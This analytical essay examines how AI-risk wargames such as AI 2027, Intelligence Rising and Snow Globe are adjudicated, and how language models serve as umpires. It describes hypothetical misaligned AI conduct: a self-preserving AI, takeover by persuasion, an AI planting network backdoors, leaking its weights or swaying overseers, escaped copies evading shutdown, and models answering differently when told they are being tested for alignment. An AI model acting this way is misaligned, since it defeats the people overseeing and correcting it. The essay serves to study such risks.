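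The exercise starts in April 2027. An American company has just built an AI that writes software better than any human. China has stolen the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone with enough computers run a copy, and AI is speeding up research on both sides. The organisers start here because they consider it the last point at which their scenario is "anywhere close to a robust prediction". They think that governments are unlikely to intervene in a major way before somebody automates research engineering, and that no AI company will soon be secure enough to keep China out. They expect governments to consider extreme moves after April 2027.

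A player who thinks Washington would have intervened a year earlier can't test that idea, because the game begins after that point.

The scenario also sets the speed of AI progress. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* (Adler, 2025) describes a session in which AI abilities grew at the pace forecast in AI 2027 and each 30-minute round covered a few months. That pace is faster than the team's best guess. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one of the scenario's writers, likens it to an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning a roughly one in five chance of progress at least that fast. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had already moved his median estimate for the explosion in AI capabilities from 2027 to 2028, and other team members had later dates. A fast timetable is reasonable for emergency practice, but it makes the game a harsh test of whether governments can react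 in time.

The timetable also explains much of why most sessions end with superintelligence. According to one player, the scenario starts about nine months before superintelligence. If a round covers three months, superintelligence arrives after three rounds, or an hour and a half of play, unless somebody prevents it. The facilitator therefore heavily influences how often it arrives by deciding how hard it is to stop.

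| Matter | Who or what settles it |
|---|---|
| Starting position in April 2027 | The scenario |
| Speed of AI progress | The scenario, unless players manage to pause or disrupt it |
| The AI's goals | Dice or a random draw from possibilities that the designers chose |
| What governments, companies and the AI attempt | The players |
| Whether the attempts work | Mostly the facilitator |
| How a country without a player responds | Presumably the facilitator |

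Other people have made their own versions. Meetup's *AI Endgame Simulation Game (ai-2027 Tabletop Exercise)* advertises a game in Munich in which each ten-minute turn represents one month, starting in May 2027. The roles included Sam Altman, Xi Jinping, the New York Times and a decentralised ecosystem of AI agents. A game by Contrary Research, set in a world inspired by the same scenario, has no dice and an AI umpire. If either game ended differently from the original, nobody could tell whether the players, the roles or the umpire had caused the difference.

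### Dice for the AI's values

Adler, an AI researcher, played the AI in a session of about a dozen people seated around a conference table. The players representing the US president and the president's chief of staff sat opposite him, and a man representing the entire AI safety community sat to his left.

His first job was to roll dice for the AI's values. The resulting AI would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity, though it was not evil. This roll probably mattered more than most of the later decisions because it determined whether the most capable character in the game was on the other players' side.

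The organisers use dice to decide the AI's values because they believe, as do Adler and many other researchers, that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended. That is a good reason to leave the values to chance, but it is no guide to what the odds should be. If four faces of a six-sided die gave the AI dangerous goals, about 20 games in 30 would have a dangerous AI, compared with about 10 if only two faces did. The number of AI takeovers would differ greatly between the two versions, even if the players were equally good. The organisers sensibly report only that the AI is "sometimes" misaligned, meaning that its goals are not the ones its developers intended.

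Adler also points out that, because he is not a superintelligence, his plans were probably all worse than a real one's. A facilitator can compensate by letting a mediocre plan succeed, or by assuming that the AI found a better one. Either way, the facilitator has to estimate what something cleverer than everyone in the room could do. In an online discussion of how to design a larger AI game, one reader suggested letting an internet audience play the AI together, so that it could do far more in a turn than the human characters, though humans would still be devising its plans.

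### Two games about a pause

Another participant has described two later sessions that changed the premise. In the first, the American government was more worried about AI and more competent than the organisers expect. It led an international agreement to pause development, and the humans won easily. In the second, the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, and it would accept neither a high risk of human extinction nor American dominance of AI. The other human players mostly did what they thought their real counterparts would do, and the AIs won easily.

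The participant attributes the difference to bargaining power. When the United States proposed the pause, its alternative was to win the race and accept some risk of losing control, so China would take almost any deal that gave it a share of the benefits. When China proposed the pause, it had less computing power and international influence than the United States, and nothing to offer an American government and company that did not care about the risk. Readers can assess this argument even if they do not trust the game's results.

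The results themselves are less informative, because each version was run only once and the AI's goals were drawn at random. If half the possible goals were dangerous, the chance that the first group drew a safe AI and the second a dangerous one would be one in four, regardless of which country wanted the pause.

In the first game, China answered the American proposal with its own, but even economic partners such as Brazil would not support it because they were afraid to oppose the United States. If nobody played Brazil, which seems likely, the facilitator had to decide how Brazil would weigh its trade with China against American anger. The ruling mattered because support from other countries could have helped China get better terms. An expert on AI forecasting has no special advantage in predicting Brazilian diplomacy, and a diplomat might have given China a better chance.

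Rulings about how persuasive the AIs were probably mattered more, because they could help determine whether the AIs won. The participant concluded that an AI could effectively take over the world by persuasion early in the game, before its persuasion was superhuman. By then everyone with power needed AI advisers, and the AIs exploited any conflict between humans. But the participant was not sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the games.

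Kokotajlo's forecasting record gives some reason for the same doubt. *Introducing AI 2027* praises a forecast he wrote in 2021 for getting most of the following years right, but lists among its errors a predicted rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen. Propaganda for the public is different from advice to a president, and the AI systems of those years were much weaker. Still, another umpire could reasonably have made the AI less persuasive, and it might then have lost the second game.

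In the second game, missile strikes with conventional warheads destroyed data centres and much of the world's computing power. The umpire had to decide how far this set back AI research, which had been advancing at a fixed speed in the scenario. Suppose the strikes destroy 80 per cent of the computing power when nine months of work remain. If research slows in proportion, the work will take 45 months, ignoring any new chips. If its speed is proportional to the square root of computing power, the work will take 20 months. At ten minutes of play per month, that is seven and a half hours or three hours and twenty minutes. The umpire's choice could therefore decide whether the AI becomes superintelligent before the session ends.

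The strikes also made Taiwan more valuable, because its factories produce many of the chips needed to replace the losses. If Taiwan adds 5 per cent of the original computing power each month, one month's output now equals a quarter of the computing power that survived. Umpires who agreed on the damage would probably agree on this too, since it follows from arithmetic.

Other rulings drew on a document or current practice. The AIs' goals included following their developers' instructions, and the players used OpenAI's published specification for its models as a reference. When a power struggle broke out inside an American AI company, it therefore mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write the AI's standing instructions. An outsider could check that interpretation against the specification. The American companies' safety tests missed the AI's desire for power because they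 mainly looked for flagrant misbehaviour that this AI would have avoided anyway. A specialist could check whether today's tests have the same weakness.

### Fifty seconds for each ruling

A rule book prepared beforehand would probably not cover all of this. The organisers want to explore what happens once governments consider extreme moves, so letting players try anything suits them, provided that the umpire knows the subject well. The team has good credentials for this. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative, and Romeo Dean, another co-author, specialises in forecasting the production and use of AI chips. If Dean is in the room, players with a question about Taiwan's factories may get a better answer from him than from a table of outcomes written in advance by a designer.

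The main complaint about this style of play comes from someone who played both an AI Futures game that lasted more than six hours and The Endgame, D. Scott Phoenix's 90-minute game for about 40 people. The participant wanted to trust each simulation to respond accurately to creative strategies, but felt that the outcomes were limited because the game master only had time for quick, improvised rulings. They learned about as much from the shorter game as from the longer one.

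In Adler's format, if 12 players each make one move in a 30-minute round and the facilitator spends ten minutes on rulings, the facilitator has an average of 50 seconds for each move. The moves can also affect each other, and 12 moves make 66 pairs. Nobody can consider that many interactions in ten minutes, so the facilitator has to guess which ones matter.

The Endgame had the same difficulty on a larger scale. Only the players' restraint and the game master's discretion limited how much a team could attempt in one turn. Three players representing the public spent two rounds complaining and then launched something like a coup against the US government. Its outcome was never resolved. A game designer who took part proposed giving each team limited amounts of manufacturing capacity, infrastructure, computing power, talent and capital. A team that wanted to build chip factories in the Texas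 desert would have to spend some of these resources, and the game master would not have to judge from scratch whether the team could build them.

Such limits would free time for the harder rulings, but the designer would have to guess what a factory costs and how long it takes to build. They would be less useful for the coup, which depends on what soldiers and officials would do. Organisers could also stop the game clock while the facilitator deliberates, or play fewer rounds.

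A hurried umpire is also likely to fall back on a familiar story. In the AI Futures exercise, that story is AI 2027.

### Authors who umpire their own scenario

The AI Futures Project says that more than a dozen tabletop exercises informed its AI 2027 scenario. The scenario's summary lists wargames among its sources, along with trend extrapolation, expert feedback, the team's experience at OpenAI and earlier forecasts. The exercise now starts from that scenario and advances AI at the same pace as the scenario, and a team member facilitates it. A session that unfolds much like the scenario is weak evidence for it, because the team's beliefs shaped both.

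Suppose the facilitator believes that a US attempt to slow down American AI companies would fail 80 per cent of the time. If one such attempt occurs in each of 30 games, about 24 will fail. That total reflects the facilitator's original estimate, with some random variation. If the team treated it as the result of 30 experiments, became more confident and made failure more prominent in its next scenario, it would have done so without any new information about governments.

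Players bring their own knowledge to the exercise, so the process is not entirely circular. Someone from an AI company may respond to a crisis in a way the AI Futures Project had not expected, and that can improve the scenario whatever the facilitator rules next. The project also used outside forecasts from FutureSearch. It claims only that its own team and many participants found the exercise helpful for thinking about how AGI might go.

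But the games have come up in arguments about whether the scenario is plausible. In one of its two endings, a committee at the leading company restricts a dangerous AI called Agent-4 before it can act. A critic asked why Agent-4 would wait when it could have planted a backdoor in the company's network, let a competitor steal its weights or quietly influenced the people deciding its fate. One of the scenario's authors called this the best objection the team had received. He replied that none of it had happened in the wargames, though perhaps the players had lacked imagination.

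He was right to add the last point. If a player thinks of the backdoor in one game out of 20, there is a 54 per cent chance that it won't come up in a dozen games (0.95¹²). Agent-4 would presumably be better at finding such moves than the people who played it.

The project's newer work raises a similar problem. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* reports that the team's AI 2040: Plan A (2026) calls for the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause in the most advanced AI research. Semafor's writer thinks the plan reads a bit like a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. The session that the humans won easily is not evidence against this criticism, because its American government wanted a pause from the start. To their credit, the organisers also played the version in which the Chinese government wanted a pause but could not get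 one.

A second umpire would reduce the circularity. The organisers could give 20 important moves from old sessions to a member of the team and an outsider, who would each set the odds independently. If the outsider consistently gave governments better odds, the result would show that the endings depended partly on who umpired. This would not slow down a live game, though somebody would have to record the moves.

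The outsider should disagree with the team about AI, since someone who shared its views would probably repeat its errors. The project already has ways to find critics. It offers $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario, and anyone who wrote one would have thought through a different future in detail. Gary Marcus, a sceptic of claims about rapid AI progress, is among the reviewers it thanks for commenting on AI 2027.

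A second umpire would not correct the starting position or the timetable. The organisers could test the effects of these by starting some games from another author's scenario and running others at half speed. Players in the slower games would have about 18 months before superintelligence, or six rounds instead of three. If governments still failed to respond, the pace would be a less likely explanation for the failure.

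The team also seems to have published very little about how its sessions went. Smith and colleagues wrote a full report on four runs of RAND's scripted exercise, while the public summary of more than 30 AI Futures iterations is a single paragraph. According to that summary, cyberattacks always occur, China sometimes invades Taiwan and a few games end in a third world war. If the team published the AI's goals, the most important rulings and the ending for each session, outsiders could check, for example, how often humans lost control even when the dice roll had produced a well-meaning AI.

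## Language models as umpires

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could relieve some of the pressure on a facilitator who has 50 seconds for each ruling. Like a free umpire, it can accept a move that no rule covers. An organiser can also have it judge the same moves a hundred times with no memory of its earlier rulings, whereas a human umpire would remember the first.

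In *Shall We Play a Game?*, Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 studies of AI in wargames and sorted them by how much freedom the players and the umpire had. Older AI methods work well in games such as chess, where rules limit both. Seminar and matrix games give both a lot of freedom, and Matlin and colleagues found few attempts to automate such games.

### Snow Globe

In 2024, the research team at In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, released a system called Snow Globe. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* describes its design, in which a language model called "control" acts as the umpire. The players can be people or other models, each with a short written persona.

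Each player receives the story so far and writes a plan without seeing anyone else's. Control then receives all the plans with the instruction "Weave these plans into a cohesive narrative of what happens in the next month." The developers add "Include unexpected consequences" so that control also supplies events nobody planned, which was the job of RAND's "Nature" group. The software adds the result to a running text record, which becomes the briefing for the next turn.

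In the data-centre game, the government might order a shutdown, the provider might plan to call its lawyers first, and the escaped system might plan to rent servers abroad. The language model, acting as control, would then write a few paragraphs about what happened, without setting odds or rolling dice. Chance enters through the model's output, which the developers randomise, so no two runs are the same. Each team can also have its own record of events, so the government's briefing would omit a copy that the system had hidden abroad. This is hard to arrange in a matrix game.

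The developers published one turn of a game in which two invented countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, dispute a province that has declared independence. Models instructed to avoid war play the two leaders and together propose 11 steps, such as talks and trade deals. In Control's account, both leaders carry out their plans, and several of the province's leaders defect to Azuristan. The account mentions no failures among the 11 steps and includes no reason for the defections, which probably matter more than anything the two leaders did. The instruction to Control may be partly responsible, because it calls for a cohesive story rather than a verdict on each plan.

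When control rules poorly, it usually repeats itself from one turn to the next or invents plans that the players never made. For example, it might report that the government had also cut the power to the data centre. A human player would object, but a fully automated run has no human players to do so.

The developers also ran the Azuristan game 60 times with different personas. A "dove" was to avoid war under any circumstances, while a "hawk" could start one to get what it wanted. Armed conflict broke out in 1 of 20 runs with two doves, 4 of 20 with a dove and a hawk, and 14 of 20 with two hawks. Adding the second hawk clearly made conflict more likely, but adding the first may have had no effect. Chance alone would split five conflicts between two sets of 20 runs at least as unevenly as one and four about a third of the time.

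The developers sensibly warn against trusting the raw probabilities. Both the players' plans and control's rulings varied between runs, so the counts don't show how much of the variation came from the rulings. They could measure this by having control rule on the same pair of plans 20 times.

The choice of model could also affect the number of wars. Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues (2025), in *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System*, report that personas running on Mistral 7B, a model small enough for a laptop, often favoured negotiation even when this was out of character. Personas running on the larger GPT-3.5 did so less. If an umpire had the same tendency, aggressive plans would lead to fewer wars than they should, and repeating the game would not reveal the problem.

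Brennan and colleagues describe the first game of a joint project with the CIA, held in April 2025. Six people used AI assistants with personas such as "Pacifist" and "Tactician" to work out a response to a geopolitical crisis. Three-quarters of those surveyed said their assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered. Presumably only four people answered, since three-quarters of six is not a whole number. The game tested assistants for players, and Brennan and colleagues report no comparison of the AI umpire's rulings with a person's.

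One view is that an AI umpire needs to hallucinate, or make things up, because it has to produce events that nobody planned but that make sense in the game. This has been called "hallucination with purpose". Verdy's umpires also had to invent what happened. But a model that invents a plausible defection can just as easily invent an order that no player gave, and the order will be equally convincing.

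### A model on the staff of the Army War College

The US Army War College, which teaches senior officers, kept people in charge of the rulings. Its earlier games for a course on China had strict rules and burdensome adjudication, and produced mixed results. In the 2026 academic year, a few seminars tried Pacific Strategy, a simpler exercise about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The US Army War College (2025) describes it as a return to the free Kriegsspiel, with a language model to ease the shortage of good umpires, a shortage that Verdy's reform had left unsolved.

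The exercise lasts three days. The first day covers a six-month crisis, the second has two turns of a month each, and the third has two turns covering 72 hours of fighting. In each turn, the teams brief the faculty and submit a map and a written plan, usually 5 to 10 pages long. The faculty discuss the main results and upload both plans to the model, along with the scenario book and course material. The model identifies where the plans conflict, recommends an outcome and writes a timeline and an intelligence report, which the faculty edit.

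When a large battle occurs, the faculty decide the outcome and the model works out the losses. In one game, the model produced a report that China's southern landing had failed and that two amphibious brigades had lost about 70 per cent of their strength. The units came from the game's handbook. The 70 per cent figure looks calculated, like the 17.1 per cent unemployment in Intelligence Rising, but the college doesn't explain where it came from.

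The faculty did not at first tell the model how to judge a plan. The model chose to assess how the plan balanced risk and decisiveness, how well it combined different kinds of forces, and how it used allies. These criteria largely matched the curriculum, so a plan that used the right vocabulary may have done well even if it would have failed in practice. The students had also used language models to help write their plans, and Epstein cites research by Panickssery and colleagues which found that AI judges favour text they have written themselves. The college does not say whether anyone checked for either problem.

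The umpire varied between seminars. A government-provided system kept freezing and losing information, so the groups switched to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, often through instructors' personal subscriptions. The faculty corrected occasional hallucinations and sometimes changed outcomes, for example to make students spend resources on recovering a disabled ship. This is reasonable in a class, where the aim is to practise planning, but it would invalidate a comparison between seminars.

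The college calls the results "universally positive" but gives no figures, and the judgment comes from the people who ran the exercise. The faculty still wanted some rules because questions such as how far an aircraft carrier can travel in 72 hours kept coming up. They concluded that agreed answers would speed up rulings and stop competitive students from calling them unfair.

### NATO's test with written rules

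If language models could follow a rule book reliably, an organiser could use them to apply existing rules to moves written in plain English. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes a test of this in Norway on 28 November 2025, using the wargame Frontlines of Rasputitsa.

In the first phase, AI played the whole game alone and produced a coherent story but made critical procedural errors. In the second, people and AI played together, and the AI taught the rules well but applied them less accurately. For the third, the organisers put the rules into structured formats, and the AI followed them much better and gave clearer rulings.

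The centre published no error rates, so "much better" could mean that the AI went from breaking half the rules to a tenth of them, or from a tenth to almost none. The people involved had also had more practice by the third phase. The first phase is still a useful warning, because an organiser who reads only the story may not notice that the umpire has broken the rules. Ordinary software can add up losses and check distances without such mistakes, so it makes sense to give the model only the parts of a ruling that need interpretation.

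### Asking the same umpire twice

Neither the War College nor NATO has published how often its model would give the same ruling twice. Epstein measured this with an exercise about an incident in July 2026, when AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The roles include the AI laboratory, investigators, a regulator and the next generation of agents.

For each action, the player states a chance of success and gives reasons for and against. The rule book converts the stated chance into a target on a 20-sided die, so a claim of 60 per cent gives a target of 9. Each reason in favour adds 1 to the roll and each reason against subtracts 1, up to a total of 3 either way. The model starts from these numbers and may adjust them under semi-rigid adjudication, but sets its own under free adjudication.

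In one example, a player claims a 60 per cent chance of success and the die shows 10. Under the rule book, the roll gains 2 for the reasons given, and the total of 12 beats the target of 9, so the action succeeds. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely on the same action and roll, sets a target of 12 and adds nothing, so the action fails.

Each of the nine games had 42 actions. At the rates Epstein found, if the same model adjudicated a game a second time, about six outcomes would change under free adjudication and one to three under semi-rigid adjudication. The effects could be larger in a live game, because players would respond to the changed outcomes, whereas Epstein's players followed a script.

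Switching to another developer's model changed outcomes only about 3 percentage points more often than asking the same model again, and nine games are too few to confirm even that difference. An organiser who worries about which model to use should therefore also worry about relying on a single answer from any model.

The overall success rate can hide these changes, even if they greatly affect which players win and lose. When a panel of four models ruled freely and their median estimate decided each outcome, 40 of the 378 outcomes differed from the rule book's. Of these, 24 changed from failure to success and 16 from success to failure, so the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279.

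One weakness of semi-rigid adjudication in this exercise is that it starts from the player's own estimate of the chance of success. A player who says 90 per cent instead of 60 needs to roll a 3 instead of a 9. The players' estimates averaged 58.5 per cent, which rose to 74.3 per cent after the rule book's adjustments for their reasons. If a model's rulings stay close to the rule book, they therefore partly reflect the player's own estimate. A table based on independent evidence would be a better starting point, but there is little such evidence for an escaped AI system.

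The models also gave little indication of which rulings were doubtful. Panel members could answer "not sure", but none did so in 1,511 rulings, and the lowest confidence any of them reported was 0.56. Disagreement within the panel was little guide to doubtful rulings either, since the panel departed from the rule book on 10.5 per cent of actions when its members disagreed widely and on 9.1 per cent when they nearly agreed. For now, the organiser has to repeat the rulings to find the unstable ones.

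### What a hundred rulings can measure

Suppose an organiser gives a model the shutdown order 100 times, with the same briefing and the same plans from the other teams, and the site shuts down in 70 of the replies. This model, with this prompt, therefore rules for a shutdown about 70 per cent of the time, give or take 9 percentage points. With 10,000 replies, the margin would be less than 1 point. But the real chance of a shutdown could still be 20 per cent, because every reply comes from the same model and could repeat the same errors about data centres.

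Using several models does not guarantee independent opinions. In a separate benchmark of Australian clinical policy, Epstein found an item on which eight AI systems were wrong, and an AI auditor agreed with them rather than with the original document. The mistake was discovered because there was a document to check, but an umpire in an invented crisis has no such document.

Agreement with human umpires would be a useful check, though people can be wrong too. Epstein has no human rulings yet but plans to have two wargamers judge 40 of the actions without seeing the models' answers. With only 40 actions, the estimated rate of agreement could be off by about 15 percentage points. The study would also need to report how often the two wargamers agreed with each other, because if they agreed on only 70 per cent of actions, it would be unreasonable to expect a model to agree with them more often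 than that.

Epstein also cites a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues in which GPT-4 agreed with human preferences between chatbots' answers more than 80 per cent of the time. This is weak support for using GPT-4 as an umpire, because an umpire has to predict an event rather than compare two answers it can already see.

Prompt wording is another source of error, and repeating the same prompt would not reveal it. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to play a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The scenarios covered all 32 combinations of five factors, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. Each model rated each scenario ten times with the basic prompt and ten times with this sentence added: "You are tested for alignment with human values."

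With that sentence, the average score fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell for every model. The reasons behind the scores seemed to change too. With the basic prompt, the chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models. With the extra sentence, this was true of only 8, and civilian victims had the largest effect on the other 12, mostly because the chance of success mattered less than before.

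The models in this experiment made decisions rather than judged whether someone else's decision would work, so an umpire's rulings might change less. Still, Chupilkin found one of the largest effects in a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose average fell from 26.8 to almost zero. Epstein used a preview version of the same model as an umpire. An organiser could test an umpire the same way, by adding or removing one sentence that has nothing to do with whether the move would succeed.

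### Ruling on what a misaligned AI could do

The AI Futures Project hopes that millions of people will eventually play the online version of its exercise without a facilitator from the team. Its call for a developer, *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, dates from before September 2025, and no public release seems to have followed by early October 2026. The call includes no method for deciding whether a move works. A language model playing the US president can refuse to sign an order, but the game needs a separate way to determine whether the AI system has already copied itself abroad.

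An automated umpire would have time to consider every move, but its speed would not help it judge what a misaligned AI could do. A model can draw on what people have written about computer break-ins, and probably also on novels, films and AI 2027 itself. Its ruling may sound equally confident whichever of these sources it most resembles.

One published finding from Epstein's exercise was that the next generation of AI agents resumed its predecessors' work in six of nine games. Under the AI umpires, the number ranged from six to nine, and it changed whenever a model ruled a second time. Gemini's semi-rigid rulings, for instance, gave eight games on the first pass and six on the second. This finding rested on only 15 rulings. Another finding, that the players adopted a condition on releasing future agents, rested on 190 rulings and held in all nine games under every umpire, except for one repeat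 in which it held in eight. The small number of rulings explains much of the difference between the two findings, so the difference does not show that models are especially unreliable about AI. But a loss-of-control game may also depend on a few rulings, such as whether a copy escaped and whether anyone noticed.

The umpire could also treat AI characters differently from human ones. A model trained to be harmless might rarely let a rogue AI succeed, while one that follows the usual plot of a science fiction film might let it succeed too often. The prompt for such a game will almost certainly mention misalignment, and Chupilkin's results suggest that such words can change a model's answers. An organiser could check by submitting the same break-in twice, attributing it first to an AI system and then to a criminal gang with the same skills, money and computers. If the odds differed, the model's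 explanation would need to include a good reason for the difference.

A model may refuse to rule on some moves. In Epstein's pilot, a model's usage policy twice blocked an action flagged as a biological risk before the model ruled on the third attempt. None of the 3,421 calls in the main experiment produced a refusal, but a player whose AI character designs a virus could get refusals more often. If the software counts a refusal as a failed action, the game will make the most dangerous plans look harder than they are.

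If the same model plays the escaped system and judges its moves, it may also accept a plan as umpire because it would have written the same plan, and it could miss the same flaw in both roles. When GPT-4 secretly played an escaped AI in a matrix game, six people at the table could object. Using a different model as umpire would reduce this risk, though both models might still miss something that a more capable system would detect.

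Epstein suggests using ordinary software to track everything it can check and a language model only for the rest. In a loss-of-control game, the software could record how many copies of the AI system exist, where they are and how much money the system has left. The model would give its odds and reasons before the software rolled the dice, so that a security specialist could later challenge a particular estimate. But the software's count of copies would still depend on earlier rulings about which ones escaped.

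## What each format can show when there is no precedent

In *Adjudication* (2013), an article in the Naval War College Review, Stephen Downes-Martin argues that the usual methods of adjudication break down when a game explores a new problem for which people have little experience or data. His examples are information warfare and a regional nuclear conflict, but a game about an escaped AI system requires the same kind of ruling. Software can count the system's copies, but somebody still has to judge which of them got away.

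He gives two main causes. Organisers treat umpires as impartial controllers when the umpires are the dominant players, and organisers make the players' decisions the main output of the game.

Most organisers invite players in order to study their decisions, but after the opening turn the players are responding to a world that the umpire has made. For example, the government's team calls foreign capitals if the umpire rules that a copy left the data centre, and drafts a press release if the umpire rules that nothing got out. The organisers then record what "the government" did, although the umpire's guess about network security determined which action the team took.

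Given this diagnosis, one remedy is to treat the umpires as players and study how they reach their rulings. In the data-centre game, the most useful result might be that a panel of engineers argued for 40 minutes about whether a copy could leave unnoticed, and none of them could name any evidence that would settle the question.

### A strike that the players never ordered

An umpire's handling of a move can look like a player's decision, as a Cold War example shows. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied the records of American crisis games from that period and found that senior officials were reluctant to use nuclear weapons in the games, even when control asked them outright whether they would. Burns and colleagues summarise his talk at the Naval War College's 2022 forum on adjudication.

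In one of the few exceptions, the team playing the Soviet Union used them. The players said they "could not think of anything else" and might have held back with more time to talk. But they had submitted the strike only as a contingency plan, and they never got the chance to order it themselves. Someone at the forum suggested that control should have asked them first, because drafting such an order is much easier than giving it.

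A researcher who counts decisions would record this game as a Soviet first strike. The archive has so few cases of nuclear use that one doubtful case matters. The refusals are better evidence, because control put the question directly and the players answered it. But the refusals may also partly reflect the setting, since another forum participant thought players did not want to look like warmongers to their colleagues.

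### Expert umpires without experience

Pete Pellegrino, who leads adjudication for the Naval War College's wargames, told the same forum that the college's large analytical games depend heavily on expert umpires. In his view, these games still have rules, because each expert applies an internal set built from their own experience, and these rules can vary dramatically from one expert to another.

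Experts often have less relevant experience than they appear to. The US Navy has not fought a comparable opponent for a very long time, and Pellegrino doubted that anyone could really tell him "how to repel 20 bombers from sea". Verdy's umpires had watched infantry attacks, but a naval expert in 2022 was extrapolating from peacetime practice to a war that nobody had fought. An expert on loss of control has to extrapolate even further.

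When players and umpires have different internal rules, they quarrel. Pellegrino calls this "SME on SME violence" (SME stands for subject-matter expert). The players see only part of the battle, receive a report that contradicts their expectations, and conclude that the umpires don't know what they are doing. Some stop taking the game seriously. Umpires could settle the argument with evidence if the problem were well understood, but when it is new, both sides may have only their professional experience to cite.

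The workload makes careful rulings harder. In Global 14B, players submitted an average of 683 orders per move. A schedule of two moves a day leaves about two hours for adjudication, so ten umpires dividing the orders between them would have about 105 seconds for each. That is longer than the 50 seconds available in the AI Futures exercise, but the umpires would also have to work out how the orders affected each other.

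Umpires in free games may also wrongly rule out unprecedented events. Avin and colleagues cite work by DeWeerd, who found that people tend to reject predictions that differ from their own, yet accept the same events once they have happened. An umpire with this tendency could reject a player's proposal as unrealistic and keep it out of the game, even if the event later happens in reality.

The Navy Warfare Development Command has come close to the remedy that Downes-Martin's diagnosis suggests. Will Startin, who designs games for the command that fleet staffs play by email, regards the white cell as a player. The teams have two weeks to prepare a move, and the umpires have two weeks to rule on it. A lead adjudicator reviews the rulings, and the umpires can show the players which assumptions and documents they used. The command's annual report focuses more on what the white cell has learned,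 such as which factors matter most to each side, than on who won.

Each move takes four weeks this way, so even a two-move game takes eight. Ministers won't play for that long, but a panel could still deliberate on their moves for two weeks after the session. Organisers of AI exercises could do this for the few rulings that determined the ending.

### Argued odds and written tables

Downes-Martin's criticism applies less to matrix games than to free games, because the players share the umpire's job and give their reasons openly. Jeremy Sepinsky of CNA recommends this style of debate for exploratory topics because "no one actually knows the parameters" that a model would need.

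Sepinsky also argues that better models would add little, because the main source of error in a wargame is that people cannot predict their own future decisions. An official may act differently in a real crisis even if the game modeled every missile correctly. This argument is persuasive for a naval battle, where the designers know roughly what a missile can do, but less so for an escaped AI system. If the umpire is wrong about whether a copy of the system survived, the players will be responding to the wrong situation, even if their decisions are sensible.

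Sepinsky expects a group's estimate to improve as more knowledgeable experts join the debate, but he also notes that people naturally compromise, which can work against that improvement. If one security specialist thinks an escape is nearly certain and another thinks it nearly impossible, they may settle on an even chance, which neither believes. For an unprecedented event, the organisers should report the disagreement and use the compromise only to keep the game moving. Sepinsky advises believing a game's story as far as one trusts its authors, so readers also need to know who the authors were.

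In a rules-based game, the designer has the most influence because they make the rulings before play begins. Critics can read the designer's tables, but they also need to know where the numbers came from. The Naval War College's Halsey programmes have run repeated games against particular opponents since 2003, using tables based on real operations, exercises and intelligence. They also use an assessment book derived from their own earlier student games. If that book includes an umpire's guess from one of those games, the guess can end up in a table years later, and each new game will seem to confirm it.

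Even these programmes leave gaps. Craig Koerner, who described them at the forum, asked what happens when an overloaded headquarters overlooks a vulnerable unit, and answered, "we really don't know". If a navy cannot model its own overloaded staff, a designer has little hope of writing a reliable table for a government dealing with thousands of AI agents. Using a computer would not help much. Writers from the Naval War College argue in War on the Rocks that adding technology to wargames does not necessarily make the analysis more rigorous, and an invented figure of 60 per cent is no better supported when software applies it.

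Pellegrino advises watching the players' decisions, while Downes-Martin lists treating those decisions as the main output as one of the reasons games fail on new problems. The two seem to contradict each other, but both can be right, depending on how many rulings come before the decision.

Umpires' rulings can't influence a choice that players make straight after the opening briefing, before any ruling has been made, so the first recommendation in a RAND exercise is fair evidence of what such a group would advise. Rulings can affect later choices, so to interpret those the organisers need to study the rulings too.

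### Matching adjudication to purpose

How precise a game needs to be also depends on its purpose. Philip Dupree of the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory presented what he called an "imperfect taxonomy" at the 2022 forum. It sorts games by whether the organisers have fixed the capability (the equipment) and the concept (the way of using it).

| Purpose | Capability and concept | What players do | Output | Depth of adjudication |
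|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discover | Both unknown | Discuss | Observations | Illustrative |
| Explore | Both vary | Suggest explanations | Hypotheses | Illustrative |
| Research | One varies, the other stays fixed | Play repeatedly | Theory | Comparative |
| Test | Both fixed | Decide | Recommendations | Granular |

In discover and explore games, an outcome only has to be plausible. The laboratory rarely plays test games, and it refers questions that need exact numbers to specialists in modelling or experiments.

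By this standard, some conclusions drawn from AI exercises go too far. Intelligence Rising lets both the technology and the policies vary, so it can produce hypotheses, but its facilitators' recommendation on nationalisation belongs in the bottom row of the table.

A test game about an advanced AI system would have to specify what the system can do. A designer can assume a set of abilities, but the result will then hold only for a system that has them.

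The research row is more promising. In a game at the Naval Postgraduate School, students played two Blue teams at the same time, one with a proposed set of undersea capabilities and one without, to compare the results. An AI exercise could give one government a list of every large data centre and withhold it from another. If the same umpire ruled on both, a general tendency to favour governments would partly cancel out, but a belief that such lists are useless would not, because it would affect only the team that had one.

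Dupree also described a way to adjudicate what a team knows. In a game about Marines hiding from an enemy, Red, his colleagues scored how well Red knew where the Marines were. Red had to say exactly what it was attacking, and the umpires used the score to judge each target separately. A government hunting an escaped system could be scored in a similar way, and would have to name the servers it wanted to shut down. The score would still rest on judgment, but the umpires would have to decide whether the government knew where the system was separately from whether it could stop it.

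### When every run ends the same way

Organisers often try to make up for doubtful rulings by playing more games. Jeff Appleget, who teaches wargaming at the Naval Postgraduate School, reminds his students that wargames do not generate statistical data. But some results from AI exercises are easy to read as statistics. In 43 games of Intelligence Rising, for example, no team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of an imminent safety concern.

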